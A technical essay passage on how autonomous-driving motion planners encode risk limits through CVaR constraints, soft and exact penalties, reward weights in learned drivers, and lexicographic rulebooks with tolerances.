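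How much stricter CVaR is depends on the shape of the tail. For a Gaussian prediction, the average of the worst 5% lies 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.64 for the 95th percentile. With a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s² and a limit of 3 m/s², the mean that the planner may impose is at most 2.17 m/s² under CVaR, compared with 2.34 m/s² under the percentile limit. However, a chance constraint with a risk level of about 2% gives the same margin for any Gaussian. The mean and standard deviation already determine the tail, so averaging over it adds no information. Similarly, Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that minimising CVaR, value at risk or variance selects the same portfolio when losses are normally distributed and the required return is binding. CVaR is useful when the prediction has a separate severe mode, such as a driver who nearly always makes room but occasionally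 hasn't noticed the merging car.

The advantage also disappears when the planner records only whether a violation occurs. Brudermüller and colleagues work this case out. Let a violation count as 1 and anything else as 0, and let p be the probability of a violation. If p is below the worst share s, that share contains all the violations and is otherwise made up of zeros, so

CVaR = p/s.

Limiting the CVaR to some number c below 1 is then the same as requiring p ≤ c · s, so the designer chooses two numbers but only their product matters. For example, a worst share of s = 5% and a limit of c = 0.2 give a chance constraint at 1%.

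A collision constraint labeled "CVaR" is hard to interpret unless the designer also explains how it grades collisions. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions. To benefit from CVaR, a planner needs a measure of how bad each collision would be, such as the 0-to-1 harm model of Geisslinger and colleagues. Many controllers grade the distance to the obstacle instead. Distance distinguishes near misses from wide ones, but once the predicted shapes of the vehicle and obstacle overlap, it measures the depth of the overlap, which is a poor guide to injury.

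### Two numbers and a scale

Using CVaR still requires choosing a threshold. A CVaR constraint needs both a confidence level and a risk tolerance, which *Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick, 2020) treats as separate inputs. The confidence level sets the share of worst outcomes to average. When that share is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as the share shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst case. The risk tolerance is the limit on the average.

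That limit is harder to get from people than a limit on braking. A driver can say whether braking at 3 m/s² for someone else's merge was acceptable, but no driver experiences the average of the worst 5% of merges, because each merge has only one outcome. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning a risk measure from how people judge risks in the relevant setting. That would give the designer a reason to choose one measure over another, but someone would still have to decide how much of that risk to allow.

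Averaging also lets mild outcomes offset severe ones within the worst share. Suppose a merge has a 1% chance of forcing an emergency stop at 8 m/s² and otherwise imposes at most 1.7 m/s². The average over the worst 5% is then at most 2.96 m/s², which is within a limit of 3 m/s². A car making 20 such merges an hour would still force an emergency stop about once every five hours. A designer can prevent the offsetting by applying CVaR to the violation score, so that all braking below the braking limit counts as zero. But limiting the average score to zero would forbid every violation, so the designer has to choose a positive limit for the score, in units even harder to interpret.

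CVaR also depends on the scale of the measure. Suppose the worst 5% of outcomes in one merge all involve braking at 5 m/s², while in another merge half involve braking at 3 m/s² and half at 6.5 m/s². The second merge has the lower average, 4.75 m/s². But if the harm to the other driver grows with the square of the deceleration, the averages become 25 and 25.6, and the first merge is better. A chance constraint gives the same result on either scale, because squaring both the braking and the limit does not change how often the braking exceeds the limit.

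Averaging is meaningful only if equal steps on the scale are equally bad, which is why Majumdar and Pavone start by assuming that all costs are in money. That assumption suits repairs and fuel, but it is much harder to accept for injuries, and harder still for a driver's annoyance at having to brake. A designer who uses m/s² directly avoids converting to money, but still assumes that going from 3 to 4 m/s² is as bad as going from 7 to 8.

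### Estimating a rare average

Dixit and colleagues note that, in most cases, planners have to approximate CVaR by sampling. With 1,000 simulated merges, the average of the worst 5% uses only 50 of them, and the average of the worst 0.1% uses one. An emergency stop with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in any of the 1,000 simulations. If the planner is measuring imposed braking, missing that stop changes the average over the worst 5% only slightly. But on a scale where a fatal crash counts a million times as much as a scrape, one missing outcome could account for nearly the whole average.

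Sampled estimates also tend to be too low, because the formula uses the t that gives the smallest value, and that t partly fits random variation in the sample. Searching many manoeuvres on the same samples adds to the error, as it does with chance constraints.

CVaR is also harder to apply when a decision unfolds over time. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies it to the cost of each step, so that existing planners for uncertain situations can account for risk with only a change to the cost. According to the paper, this may underestimate the risk of a whole trajectory when costs are strongly correlated. For example, when a car merges in front of a driver who is looking at a phone, the costs of successive steps are strongly correlated because the danger lasts as long as the driver is distracted.

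Applying CVaR to the whole trajectory can make the planner inconsistent. Suppose the driver behind is equally likely to be one of two types. The first always brakes at 3 m/s². The second brakes at 1 m/s², except for a 2.5% chance of braking at 5 m/s². For either type, the average over the worst 5% is 3 m/s², which just meets the limit. Before the planner knows the type, the worst 5% consists of the second type's hard braking and some of the first type's braking, and the average is 3.5 m/s². The planner therefore rejects the merge, although it would accept it after learning the driver's type, whichever it was. Majumdar and Pavone recommend avoiding such reversals by nesting one-step risk measures, from the last step back to the first. They concede that the result is harder to interpret, which matters if a regulator has to approve the limit.

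### Controllers that adjust the risk level themselves

Several recent controllers adjust the share of worst outcomes they average, or the safety margin, while they run. Most build on a barrier function, a number that is positive while the robot is safe, such as its distance from an obstacle beyond a required minimum. The controller lets this number shrink by at most a set fraction per step, so the robot must slow down as it approaches an obstacle. A CVaR barrier function applies the same rule to the average of the worst share of predicted values.

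A fixed share of worst outcomes can be too small, leaving the robot with no permissible command, or too large, letting it pass too close to obstacles. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller that starts with a share near zero at every step and raises it until some command satisfies the constraint. The controller also enlarges the safety distance when the robot and an obstacle are approaching each other. People still choose the basic safety distance, the rate at which the barrier may shrink, the noise model and a cap on the share, which the researchers set at 0.5 before adjusting it for the larger safety distance.

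They tested the adaptive controller in 120 simulated arrangements of five moving obstacles that made no attempt to avoid the robot, and it succeeded in 91.7% of them. With the same enlarged safety distance but a fixed share, the success rate was 68.1% for a share of 1% and 74.1% for a share of 99%. The collision rate was 5.8% with the adaptive share, 0.7% with the fixed share of 1% and 5.2% with the fixed share of 99%. The strictest controller, with the 1% share, failed mostly by running out of permissible commands, which counts as a failure in this test even if the robot hits nothing. The adaptive controller avoided that by accepting more risk whenever it had few options left, but it collided about eight times as often as the strictest one. That may be the right trade at the end of a slip road, where stopping is dangerous too, but it is harder to defend on an empty side street where the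 car could wait.

*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network by trial and error to propose a command, an extra safety margin and a worst share for each nearby obstacle. An optimisation step then changes the command as little as possible to satisfy the CVaR constraints. Among 20 obstacles, the robot reached its goal in 97.0% of runs and collided in 2.6%. The earlier adaptive method reached the goal in only 52.0% of runs, slightly worse than a fixed share (54.6%) and an ordinary barrier function that ignores uncertainty (57.0%). Adapting the share by a simple search therefore lost its earlier advantage in a denser crowd with a robot that has to turn before it can change direction.

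Learning the risk level accounts for only part of the improvement, and learning the margin of extra distance mattered more. When the researchers fixed how the risk was divided among obstacles but let the network adjust the margin, success fell from 97.0% to 92.0%. It fell to 85.4% when they fixed only the margin, and to 84.8% when they fixed both.

A person still sets the total of the worst shares (0.5 per step), the range of the margin and the training rewards (+20 for reaching the goal and −20 for a collision). The total strongly affects the safety guarantee. In the simplest version, *DiffCVaR* guarantees that the robot remains safe for K steps with probability at least (1 − 0.5)^K, which is about 0.1% after one second (ten steps). A tighter bound, which uses the Gaussian relation between CVaR and chance constraints, gives about 10%. Both are far below the 97% success rate, so the guarantee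 explains almost none of that rate, which is evidence about the trained robot in this simulator. The simulator also gave the controller the true distribution of the obstacles' movements, which no car has.

*When to Probe and When to Act* (2026), a study of interactive driving, requires a larger CVaR margin when the other driver's character is more uncertain. The margin shrinks towards a base value as the car gathers more information about the driver. The designer chooses the base value and how much margin each unit of uncertainty adds.

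Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025), in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, keep the worst share at 5% and vary when the constraint applies. Their simulated car normally uses a barrier function with slack, which lets it fall short of the constraint with a penalty. A monitor counts the steps that miss a chosen safety margin, and the car switches to a CVaR controller when too many have accumulated. They allowed one bad step in any five and set the margin at 1 metre, and from these numbers derived a cap of 3.8 on how far a bad step may fall short. This is the largest shortfall that four good steps can offset. It is slightly below four because earlier steps count for a little less.

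The hardest test had three pedestrians whose detected positions could be wrong by up to 5 metres in each direction. Over 300 runs, the car stayed more than 2.8 metres from every pedestrian 67% of the time with the slack controller alone and 98% of the time with a strict CVaR constraint at every step. Two versions of the budgeted controller achieved 94% and 96%. They passed pedestrians at average minimum distances of 7.1 and 8.3 metres, compared with 11.3 metres for the strict controller, and took less than half the computing time. They also returned closer to the planned path.

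These gains came with roughly 12 to 18 failures in 300 runs, compared with 6 for the strict controller. The monitor controls when to switch, but the designers decided whether a shorter detour was worth those extra failures when they chose the window, the number of bad steps and the margin. Even the strict controller uses few samples to estimate CVaR. At each step it combines 10 possible positions of the car with 10 of the pedestrian, so the worst 5% is five of 100 pairs, and all five can involve the same extreme pedestrian position.

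## Charging for violations instead of forbidding them (soft penalties)

A car travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) with a hard comfort limit of 2.5 m/s² on its braking cannot stop in less than

14² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 39.2 m.

If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the car will still be doing 8.4 m/s (about 30 km/h) when it reaches them. Braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it half a metre short. Braking that hard is uncomfortable but well within what a car can do on a dry road, and no passenger would want the planner to hit a pedestrian to spare them the discomfort.

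A soft penalty lets the planner exceed the limit but penalises it for doing so. This one rule covers pedestrians, cyclists, stopped lorries and fallen branches, so the designer does not have to write a separate exception for each.

One argument for soft penalties is that discomfort is graded, so the penalty for it should be too. Braking at 2.6 m/s² should get a slightly larger penalty than braking at 2.5, and braking at 5 a much larger one. Another is that a planner should never be left without an option. Penalties rank all the options, including the bad ones, so the planner can always choose the best available.

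Engineers usually soften only some constraints. Tyre grip stays a hard constraint because accepting a penalty cannot increase it. Limits on comfort and courtesy reflect what people want, so a planner can exceed them for a good enough reason.

### Slack variables

The usual way to soften a limit is to add a slack variable, s, which is the amount by which the planner lets itself exceed the limit. With braking a, limit L and weight w, the planner minimises

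main cost + w · s, subject to a ≤ L + s and s ≥ 0.

Slack costs something, so the planner uses no more than it needs. At the best solution, s therefore equals the violation score.

This penalty is linear, so each additional m/s² over the limit adds the same amount. Exceeding the limit by 4 m/s² once adds as much penalty as exceeding it by 1 m/s² four times. A quadratic penalty, w · s², makes the penalty for the single large violation four times the total for the four small ones, which seems closer to how people experience hard braking. But a quadratic penalty is almost flat just above the limit, where the penalty for an excess of 0.1 m/s² is only a hundredth of the penalty for 1 m/s². A planner that gains anything by braking harder will therefore exceed the limit at least slightly.

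### When a penalty gives the same answer as the hard limit

Suppose a planner has to stop a car from 10 m/s as quickly as possible. Braking at a constant a m/s² takes 10/a seconds. With a hard limit of 2 m/s², the planner brakes at exactly 2 m/s² and the car stops in 5 seconds. The table shows how it brakes under soft penalties for exceeding that limit.

| Weight w | Braking with a linear penalty (m/s²) | Braking with a quadratic penalty (m/s²) |
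|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2.5 | 2.00 | 2.36 |
| 25 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| 250 | 2.00 | 2.005 |

At 2 m/s², braking slightly harder saves time at a rate of 10/a² = 2.5 seconds per m/s². Once the linear penalty's weight is at least that large, the penalty for exceeding the limit outweighs the time saved, so the planner behaves exactly as it would under the hard limit. Raising the weight further changes nothing. With the quadratic penalty, the violation shrinks as the weight grows but never disappears.

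Control engineers call the linear version an exact penalty because, above some finite weight, it gives the same answer as the hard limit whenever the limit can be met. A quadratic penalty would need an infinite weight to do that. The standard reference, *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000), applies exact penalties to controllers that repeatedly optimise a short plan and carry out its first part.

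This largely answers the worry that softening a limit means abandoning it. A planner with a hard constraint against collisions and an exact penalty on braking above 2.5 m/s² would keep to the comfort limit on an ordinary drive. It would brake at a little over 3.9 m/s² to avoid the pedestrian, incurring a violation score of about 1.4.

The difficulty is that the weight needed depends on the situation. A car stopping from 30 m/s takes 30/a seconds, so at 2 m/s² harder braking saves 7.5 seconds per m/s². A weight of 5 would hold the slower car to the limit, while the faster one would brake at 2.45 m/s². To be safe, the designer needs a weight above the largest value that any situation will produce, and nobody knows that value in advance. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that too small a linear term loses exactness, and shows by example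 that a large one can do harm as well. One way this could happen in a car is that, when the limit cannot be met, a huge weight on braking swamps the other soft goals, so the planner passes closer to a cyclist to save 0.1 m/s². (Designers sometimes use very large weights deliberately, to imitate a strict order of priority.)

### The price implied by a limit

The 2.5 seconds per m/s² in the example is the limit's shadow price, which is the rate at which the main objective improves as the limit is loosened, measured at the current limit. A limit of 2.5 m/s² has a shadow price of 10 ÷ 2.5² = 1.6 seconds per m/s². So a designer who chooses a limit of 2 m/s² over 2.5 m/s² implicitly places a higher value on gentle braking.

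Conversely, a planner with no braking limit but a penalty of 2.5 seconds for every m/s² of braking would also choose 2 m/s². So in simple problems like this one, setting a limit that affects the plan trades comfort against time, even if someone chose the limit to avoid that trade.

A fixed limit and a fixed penalty give different results when the situation changes. A fixed limit of 2 m/s² implies a penalty of 1.25 seconds per m/s² for a car stopping from 5 m/s, 2.5 from 10 m/s and 7.5 from 30 m/s. With a fixed penalty of 2.5 seconds per m/s², the braking varies instead, from 1.4 m/s² at 5 m/s to 2 at 10 m/s and 3.5 at 30 m/s. If passengers simply dislike braking in proportion to its strength, a fixed penalty treats them consistently. A fixed limit makes more sense if they are standing in a shuttle bus and start to fall at some level of braking.

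Shadow prices are also useful to a designer who ends up choosing a limit, because they describe a trade-off that passengers can judge. Passengers may find it hard to say whether they would accept a slightly longer stop, at a rate of 2.5 seconds for each m/s² of gentler braking, but they can at least try both stops and say which was better.

### Compromises that no weight can reach

The match between limits and penalties depends on the problem being convex, which roughly means that mixing two acceptable plans gives another acceptable plan that is no worse than the weighted average of the two. Merging is not convex, since a car cannot merge half ahead of another car and half behind it. Suppose the planner has three options.

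| Option | Delay (s) | Imposed braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Go in ahead immediately | 0 | 3 |
| Adjust speed, then go in ahead | 5 | 2 |
| Go in behind | 10 | 0 |

If the planner minimises delay + w × imposed braking, the car goes in ahead immediately when w is below 3.33 seconds per m/s² and goes in behind when w is above it. At exactly 3.33, the total is 10 for both extremes and 11.7 for the middle option, so the planner never chooses the middle option at any weight. A small increase in w past 3.33 therefore switches the car from the roughest behaviour available to the most timid.

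A limit of 2 m/s² selects the middle option straight away. Most people may well choose that option too, because it spares the other driver the hardest braking and delays the passenger half as long as going in behind would.

A penalty that applies only above 2 m/s² can also select the compromise, provided the weight is more than 5. But the shadow price doesn't indicate how large the weight must be. It is zero here because raising the limit from 2 to 2.1 m/s² makes no better option available. With this penalty, the designer still has to choose a limit as well as a weight.

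### The crash rates that published weights implied

Weights matter most in planners trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the typical driving reward as a weighted sum of terms such as progress, safety and comfort. A collision is then one more penalty in the sum, and its weight determines how much progress offsets it.

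The clearest attempt to work out what such weights imply is now several years old. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers and reconstructed the rewards in ten of them, mostly by writing to the researchers. They then compared three drives. In one the car arrives, in another it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine scored the crash above staying parked. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world standards.)

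For the other two, they calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. One reward, for crossing a junction, gives +1 for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Arriving after 4 seconds scores 0.8, crashing halfway scores −10.1, and staying parked until the 20-second time limit scores −1. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point is

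0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p ≈ 0.835. A car that crashed on one trip in six would score as well as one that never moved. As each trip is about 20 metres long, that is one collision every 0.11 km. The other reward breaks even at about one crash in 26 trips of 40 metres, or one every 1.02 km. Even this stricter reward would favour driving with a crash rate 2,000 times the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

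That last comparison is unfair to the learned drivers, because both tasks consist of junctions or bends, while the figures for human drivers include long stretches of easy road. But one crash in 26 trips is far too many regardless of how humans perform.

The numbers also show what the weights implied, which may not be what their designers wanted. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained car drove satisfactorily. A reward tuned this way can produce decent driving even if it would rank a terrible driver above a parked car, and nobody notices the problem until the reward is used in a situation it was not tuned on.

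One practical defence of lenient weights is that a driving policy crashes constantly early in training, so a realistic penalty may teach it only to stay still. Knox and colleagues answer that the penalty can start small and rise to its true value as the driving improves. The final reward would then reflect a level of risk that someone was willing to defend.

### Weights in newer learned drivers

No later survey seems to have repeated the calculation, but some newer papers publish enough of their reward values to try it. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for each collision. Its simulated cars carry on after a crash, so a car that hits something once and still arrives scores 0.25, more than the zero it would get for staying parked. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban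 Driving* gives +25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On those numbers alone, and counting a parked car as zero, a car that hits five pedestrians or cyclists for every three arrivals scores the same as one that never moves. That paper also measures risk separately, so the reward is probably not its only protection, and a driver trained in simulation need not be used on real roads, but the problem that Knox and colleagues found has not gone away.

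A weight is also a poor predictor of how the trained car will behave. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy that receives its reward weights as an input, so they could change one weight at a time without retraining it. Cutting the collision weight from 3 to 0.3 raised the rate of at-fault collisions only from 3.7% to 4.9%. Removing the comfort weight, which was just 0.015, raised comfort violations from 0.62 to 5.12 per drive and made the car faster. Cutting the lane-alignment weight to about a fiftieth of its original value had no clear effect.

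A crash also ends the drive, and with it any chance of the reward for arriving, which would explain the odd collision result. The driver probably had enough reason to avoid crashing even without the penalty. The collision weight of 3 was therefore only part of what the driver lost by crashing, and a regulator who read only the list of weights would have been misled.

Some designers let the passenger influence the weights. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a simulated taxi in which a language model sorts spoken requests into "fast", "comfort" and "stop". The first two select different trained driving policies. The fast policy has a weight of 3 each on speed and on keeping a typical human gap to the car in front. The comfort policy has 1.5 on each and a penalty equal to the square of the jerk. Neither crashed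 in 25 simulated runs each. The comfort policy was only slightly slower on average (4.40 m/s against 4.51) and kept about twice the time gap. The language model classified 32 of 33 test requests correctly, but its one error was to classify a request to stop as "comfort".

The passenger here chooses between two sets of weights but doesn't set any of them. Braoui and colleagues arrived at the penalties by "empirical fine-tuning", and no passengers rated the rides. Choosing the fast mode halves the collision penalty relative to the reward for speed, even though the penalty is 50 in both modes. The reward for speed is up to 3 per second in the fast mode and 1.5 in the comfort mode, so a collision cancels the reward from about 17 seconds of driving at the speed limit in the fast mode and 33 seconds in the comfort mode.

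### Can anyone explain the weights?

That example supports *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which finds hand-set collision penalties hard to interpret because they depend so heavily on the size of the other rewards and penalties. A limit of 3 m/s² can be understood by itself, but a weight of 50 has meaning only relative to the other weights. Interpretation gets harder as more weights are added. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses ten numbers for driving style alone, including 0.30 for the rate of turning and 0.03 for jerk, alongside a base collision penalty of 5. According to *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), most earlier research set its weights by expert knowledge, which gives an outsider little explanation of why jerk should get 0.03.

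Learning the penalties from human driving doesn't remove the need to choose a threshold. *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) fits a score that is low when a car moves as the recorded drivers did. The paper calls the result a soft constraint, but its planner requires the score to be at most 0.05, alongside a hard cap of 5 m/s² on acceleration. In the terms used here, the chosen limit of 0.05 is a hard constraint on a learned score.

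The best reply to the complaint is to use units that people understand. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the costs can be added without further weights. For deaths, they suggest the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks. The US Department of Transportation's figure was $11.6 million in 2020. There is no official figure for the irritation of a passenger or another driver, so a designer would have to find out what people would pay to avoid it. That is hard, but the answer would at least reflect what people value. A designer can also publish what the weights imply, such as the break-even crash rate, which anyone can judge without knowing how the reward works.

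### Small gains against a serious harm

The deeper objection is that a sum lets enough small gains outweigh a serious harm. Learned drivers have also found unintended ways to collect small gains. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewards the car at every moment for driving at the ideal speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in the simulator stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so the car sometimes learned to wait at a green light for the next red one. Many of the trained cars eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached a green light.

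Jaeger and colleagues limit the total reward instead. Their car earns reward only for completing its route, up to 100%. Speeding and similar violations multiply the reward at that moment by a factor below one, and a crash ends the drive. With large training batches, this design scored 38 on a driving benchmark and the older reward scored 2, but with small batches the older reward scored higher, 34 to 21. The car can still trade violations for progress, since a factor of one half means that it loses half the reward for progress made while speeding. But it can no longer earn unlimited reward by standing still.

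That fixes the loophole but doesn't answer the moral objection. Knox and colleagues answer that small gains outweigh safety only when the weights are wrong. If fuel and collisions were both weighted correctly, saving fuel would hardly ever justify extra crash risk. For example, if a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, saving one second is worth about half a cent. At the official value of a statistical life, that justifies a risk of death of at most 1 in 2.1 billion. A planner using those values would be very cautious about merging faster to save a second.

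But at the same prices, it would accept one death in exchange for saving one second on each of 2.1 billion merges, and the person who died might not be one of the people who saved time. Defenders of penalties can reply that limits on risk also allow some deaths. At $11.6 million per death, the European ceiling of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour amounts to $1.16 of risk for every hour of driving. Anyone who allows cars on the road has accepted some exchange of this kind, and a penalty weight makes it explicit.

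That reply rebuts the view that a limit avoids trading lives against time, but it doesn't address the view that no number of saved seconds can make up for a death.

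## Ranking preferences in order of priority (lexicographic methods)

Someone who believes that no amount of saved time can make up for a death wants a planner that compares options on safety first and considers time only when they are equally safe. Lexicographic ordering applies this idea to a whole list of preferences, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

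One argument for ranking preferences is that people can often say which of two rules matters more without being able to say how much more. Most drivers would cross a solid line to avoid a crash, but few could say how many metres on the wrong side of the line are as bad as a dented bumper. An order of priority avoids the need for that exchange rate, which a weighted sum requires. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, use such orders to specify how the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy, should behave. They write that national regulations based on public debate would ideally set the priorities. People can at least debate whether protecting pedestrians ranks above staying in lane without knowing how the software works.

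Censi and colleagues also argue that a specification should cover what the car does when it has to break a rule. Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h and the violation score is 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise. Once the car has exceeded the limit, slowing down again doesn't improve its score. If the score is instead the time spent above the limit, slowing down sooner keeps it lower, and multiplying that time by the largest excess also discourages higher speeds. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes. Their approach never treats a situation as infeasible. If every outcome is terrible, the car must "keep calm and choose the least catastrophic option".

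Ranking preferences by priority is also less sensitive to the scale of measurement than using CVaR or a penalty. If it is certain how hard each of two merges will make the other driver brake, the gentler merge still ranks first after both figures are squared. The advantage shrinks when outcomes are uncertain, because the planner then has to average or otherwise summarise the scores before ranking them.

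### Comparing trajectories with a rulebook

A rulebook is a set of driving rules, each with a violation score, arranged by priority. Censi and colleagues arrange the rules in a pre-order, a ranking that can leave some pairs of rules unranked relative to each other. Every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and the relation is transitive, so if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Two rules have equal rank if each ranks at least as high as the other, and they are incomparable if neither does.

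Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less than y. In one of the paper's examples, a car with an obstacle ahead in its lane has four possible trajectories. A score of 1 means a violation.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Path length |
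|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | third shortest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Blockage has the highest priority. Lane keeping and clearance both rank below it, with no ranking between them, and path length comes last.

Trajectory c does worse than a on lane keeping and path length, but it does better on blockage, which ranks above both, so c is at least as good as a. Trajectory a is not at least as good as c, because a does worse on blockage and no rule ranks above blockage. Trajectory c is therefore strictly better.

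The rulebook leaves trajectories b and c incomparable. Trajectory b does worse on clearance, and c does worse on lane keeping. Blockage is the only rule ranked above either of these, and the two trajectories are equal on it, so neither is at least as good as the other.

Censi and colleagues allow such gaps deliberately, following the maxim that "good specifications specify little". But a car that meets the obstacle must still act, so the developer has to fill the gap. Trajectory b is best if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and c is best if clearance ranks higher. If a regulator writes the rulebook and leaves this pair unranked, the manufacturer decides how close the car may pass.

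When every rule has its own place in a single list, the method reduces to ordinary lexicographic ordering. In the paper, designers can merge the scores of equally ranked rules into one, for example by adding them with positive weights. Merging requires the exchange rates that an order of priority was meant to avoid, though only within a rank.

### Where thresholds return

Every violation score needs a threshold at which it rises above zero, such as the minimum clearance in the obstacle example. The exact threshold matters more under a strict priority order than under a soft penalty. Suppose the required clearance is 1 metre and the car passes at 0.99 metres. Under a soft penalty, the missing centimetre adds so little that a small saving in time can outweigh it. Under a strict order, no saving in time can outweigh it, because clearance ranks higher.

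Censi and colleagues let designers set the minimum clearance by hand but suggest learning it from data, so that cars can adapt to the local driving culture. They argue that learning it cannot compromise safety, even if someone tampers with the data, because the safety rules keep the highest priority. This is true only for what those rules measure. If the top rule counts only collisions, a car can pass a cyclist with 10 centimetres to spare without violating it.

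The other threshold is the tolerance, the largest difference in scores that still counts as a tie. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, show why it is needed. Suppose lower scores are better, and one trajectory scores 3.005 on the first rule and 100 on the second, while another scores 3.006 and 2. Strict ordering selects the first trajectory because it is 0.001 better on the first rule, even though it is 98 worse on the second. Without a tolerance, the lower-ranked rules have almost no effect on which trajectory is chosen.

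Tolerances have their own difficulties. Suppose a planner ranks imposed braking first and delay second, with a tolerance of 0.5 m/s².

| Option | Imposed braking (m/s²) | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 8 |
| B | 2.4 | 5 |
| C | 2.8 | 2 |

If the planner compares two options at a time, B beats A and C beats B, because each pair ties on braking and the quicker option wins. But A beats C, because C's score of 2.8 is more than 0.5 above A's 2.0, so the preferences are circular. Measuring the tolerance from the best available score avoids this. A and B are then within 0.5 of the best, and the planner picks B because it is quicker. However, if A becomes unavailable, the best score is 2.4, C comes within the tolerance, and the planner switches from B to C, which gives a rougher ride, even though it was not going to use A.

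Halder and colleagues instead use fixed intervals, so two violations in the same interval tie regardless of the other options. They suggest, for example, that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h is practically the same, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much worse. Fixed intervals never produce cyclic preferences, but each boundary is a new cutoff. With boundaries at 2.5 and 3 m/s², braking at 2.49 m/s² ranks above braking at 2.51 m/s², which ties with braking at 2.99 m/s².

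Their driving experiments use 12 rules. The top two, which cover the vehicle's physical limits and collisions, are pass-or-fail, and each of the other ten has 31 violation intervals. The researchers chose an upper value for each of these ten by hand and spaced the boundaries evenly below it. They did not have to weigh the rules against each other, but they still had to decide how large a difference matters on each rule.

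### Strict priority under uncertainty

Philosophers call a strict ranking of moral reasons lexical priority, and Huemer argues that it cannot handle risk. A theory might hold, for example, that no benefit can justify killing an innocent person. If this prohibition applies only when the death is certain, it almost never applies, because hardly any act is certain to kill. If it applies whenever death is possible, it is absurdly demanding, because every car journey carries some chance of killing someone. If it applies above some threshold probability, two acts can each be permissible even though doing both is not, as in Jackson and Smith's case of the two skiers.

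A planner that puts exact collision probability first has the second problem. If it could stay parked, it would.

One reply is to ignore sufficiently small differences between risks, as Wongpiromsarn's planner does, but these differences add up. Suppose a planner ignores differences in collision probability of up to one in a million per merge. A car that merges 20 times an hour and uses the whole allowance each time will have, on average, one extra collision every 50,000 hours. A manufacturer can manage this in practice by working back from an acceptable total for its fleet to a tolerance, but it then has to justify that total.

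A tolerance also makes the planner trade risk for comfort in an odd way. Any improvement in comfort can justify an added risk just within the tolerance, but no improvement can justify one just beyond it. The planner will therefore accept an extra collision risk of nine in ten million for a reduction in jerk that no passenger would notice. A soft penalty with any realistic weight on collisions would reject that exchange.

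Other replies question whether the objection applies to every theory with strict priorities. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* defends theories that forbid certain acts regardless of the good they would do. It distinguishes types of these theories that the debate had conflated and proves possibility and impossibility results about them. A strict ranking of outcomes also doesn't determine how to rank gambles over them. A planner could give first priority to the probability of a collision, the expected harm, or the average harm in the worst 5% of cases, and each choice gives different behaviour. The objection is decisive against giving strict priority to an exact probability, but a priority with a tolerance can still rule out large sacrifices of safety for comfort.

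### A maximum risk with a fallback

The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues describe combines a strict order at the top with weights underneath. For each candidate trajectory, it calculates the risk to every road user as collision probability times harm. Both factors change during a manoeuvre, so the planner takes the largest product at any moment. For example, a collision probability of 2% with harm 0.1 gives a risk of 0.002, and a later moment with a probability of 0.5% and harm 0.6 gives 0.003, so the trajectory's risk to that person is 0.003. Because it takes the largest value rather than a sum, the planner doesn't count one dangerous encounter many times over. The automated car may collide with several others, and for the purposes of the maximum, its own risks combine as

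R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)(1 − R₃)…

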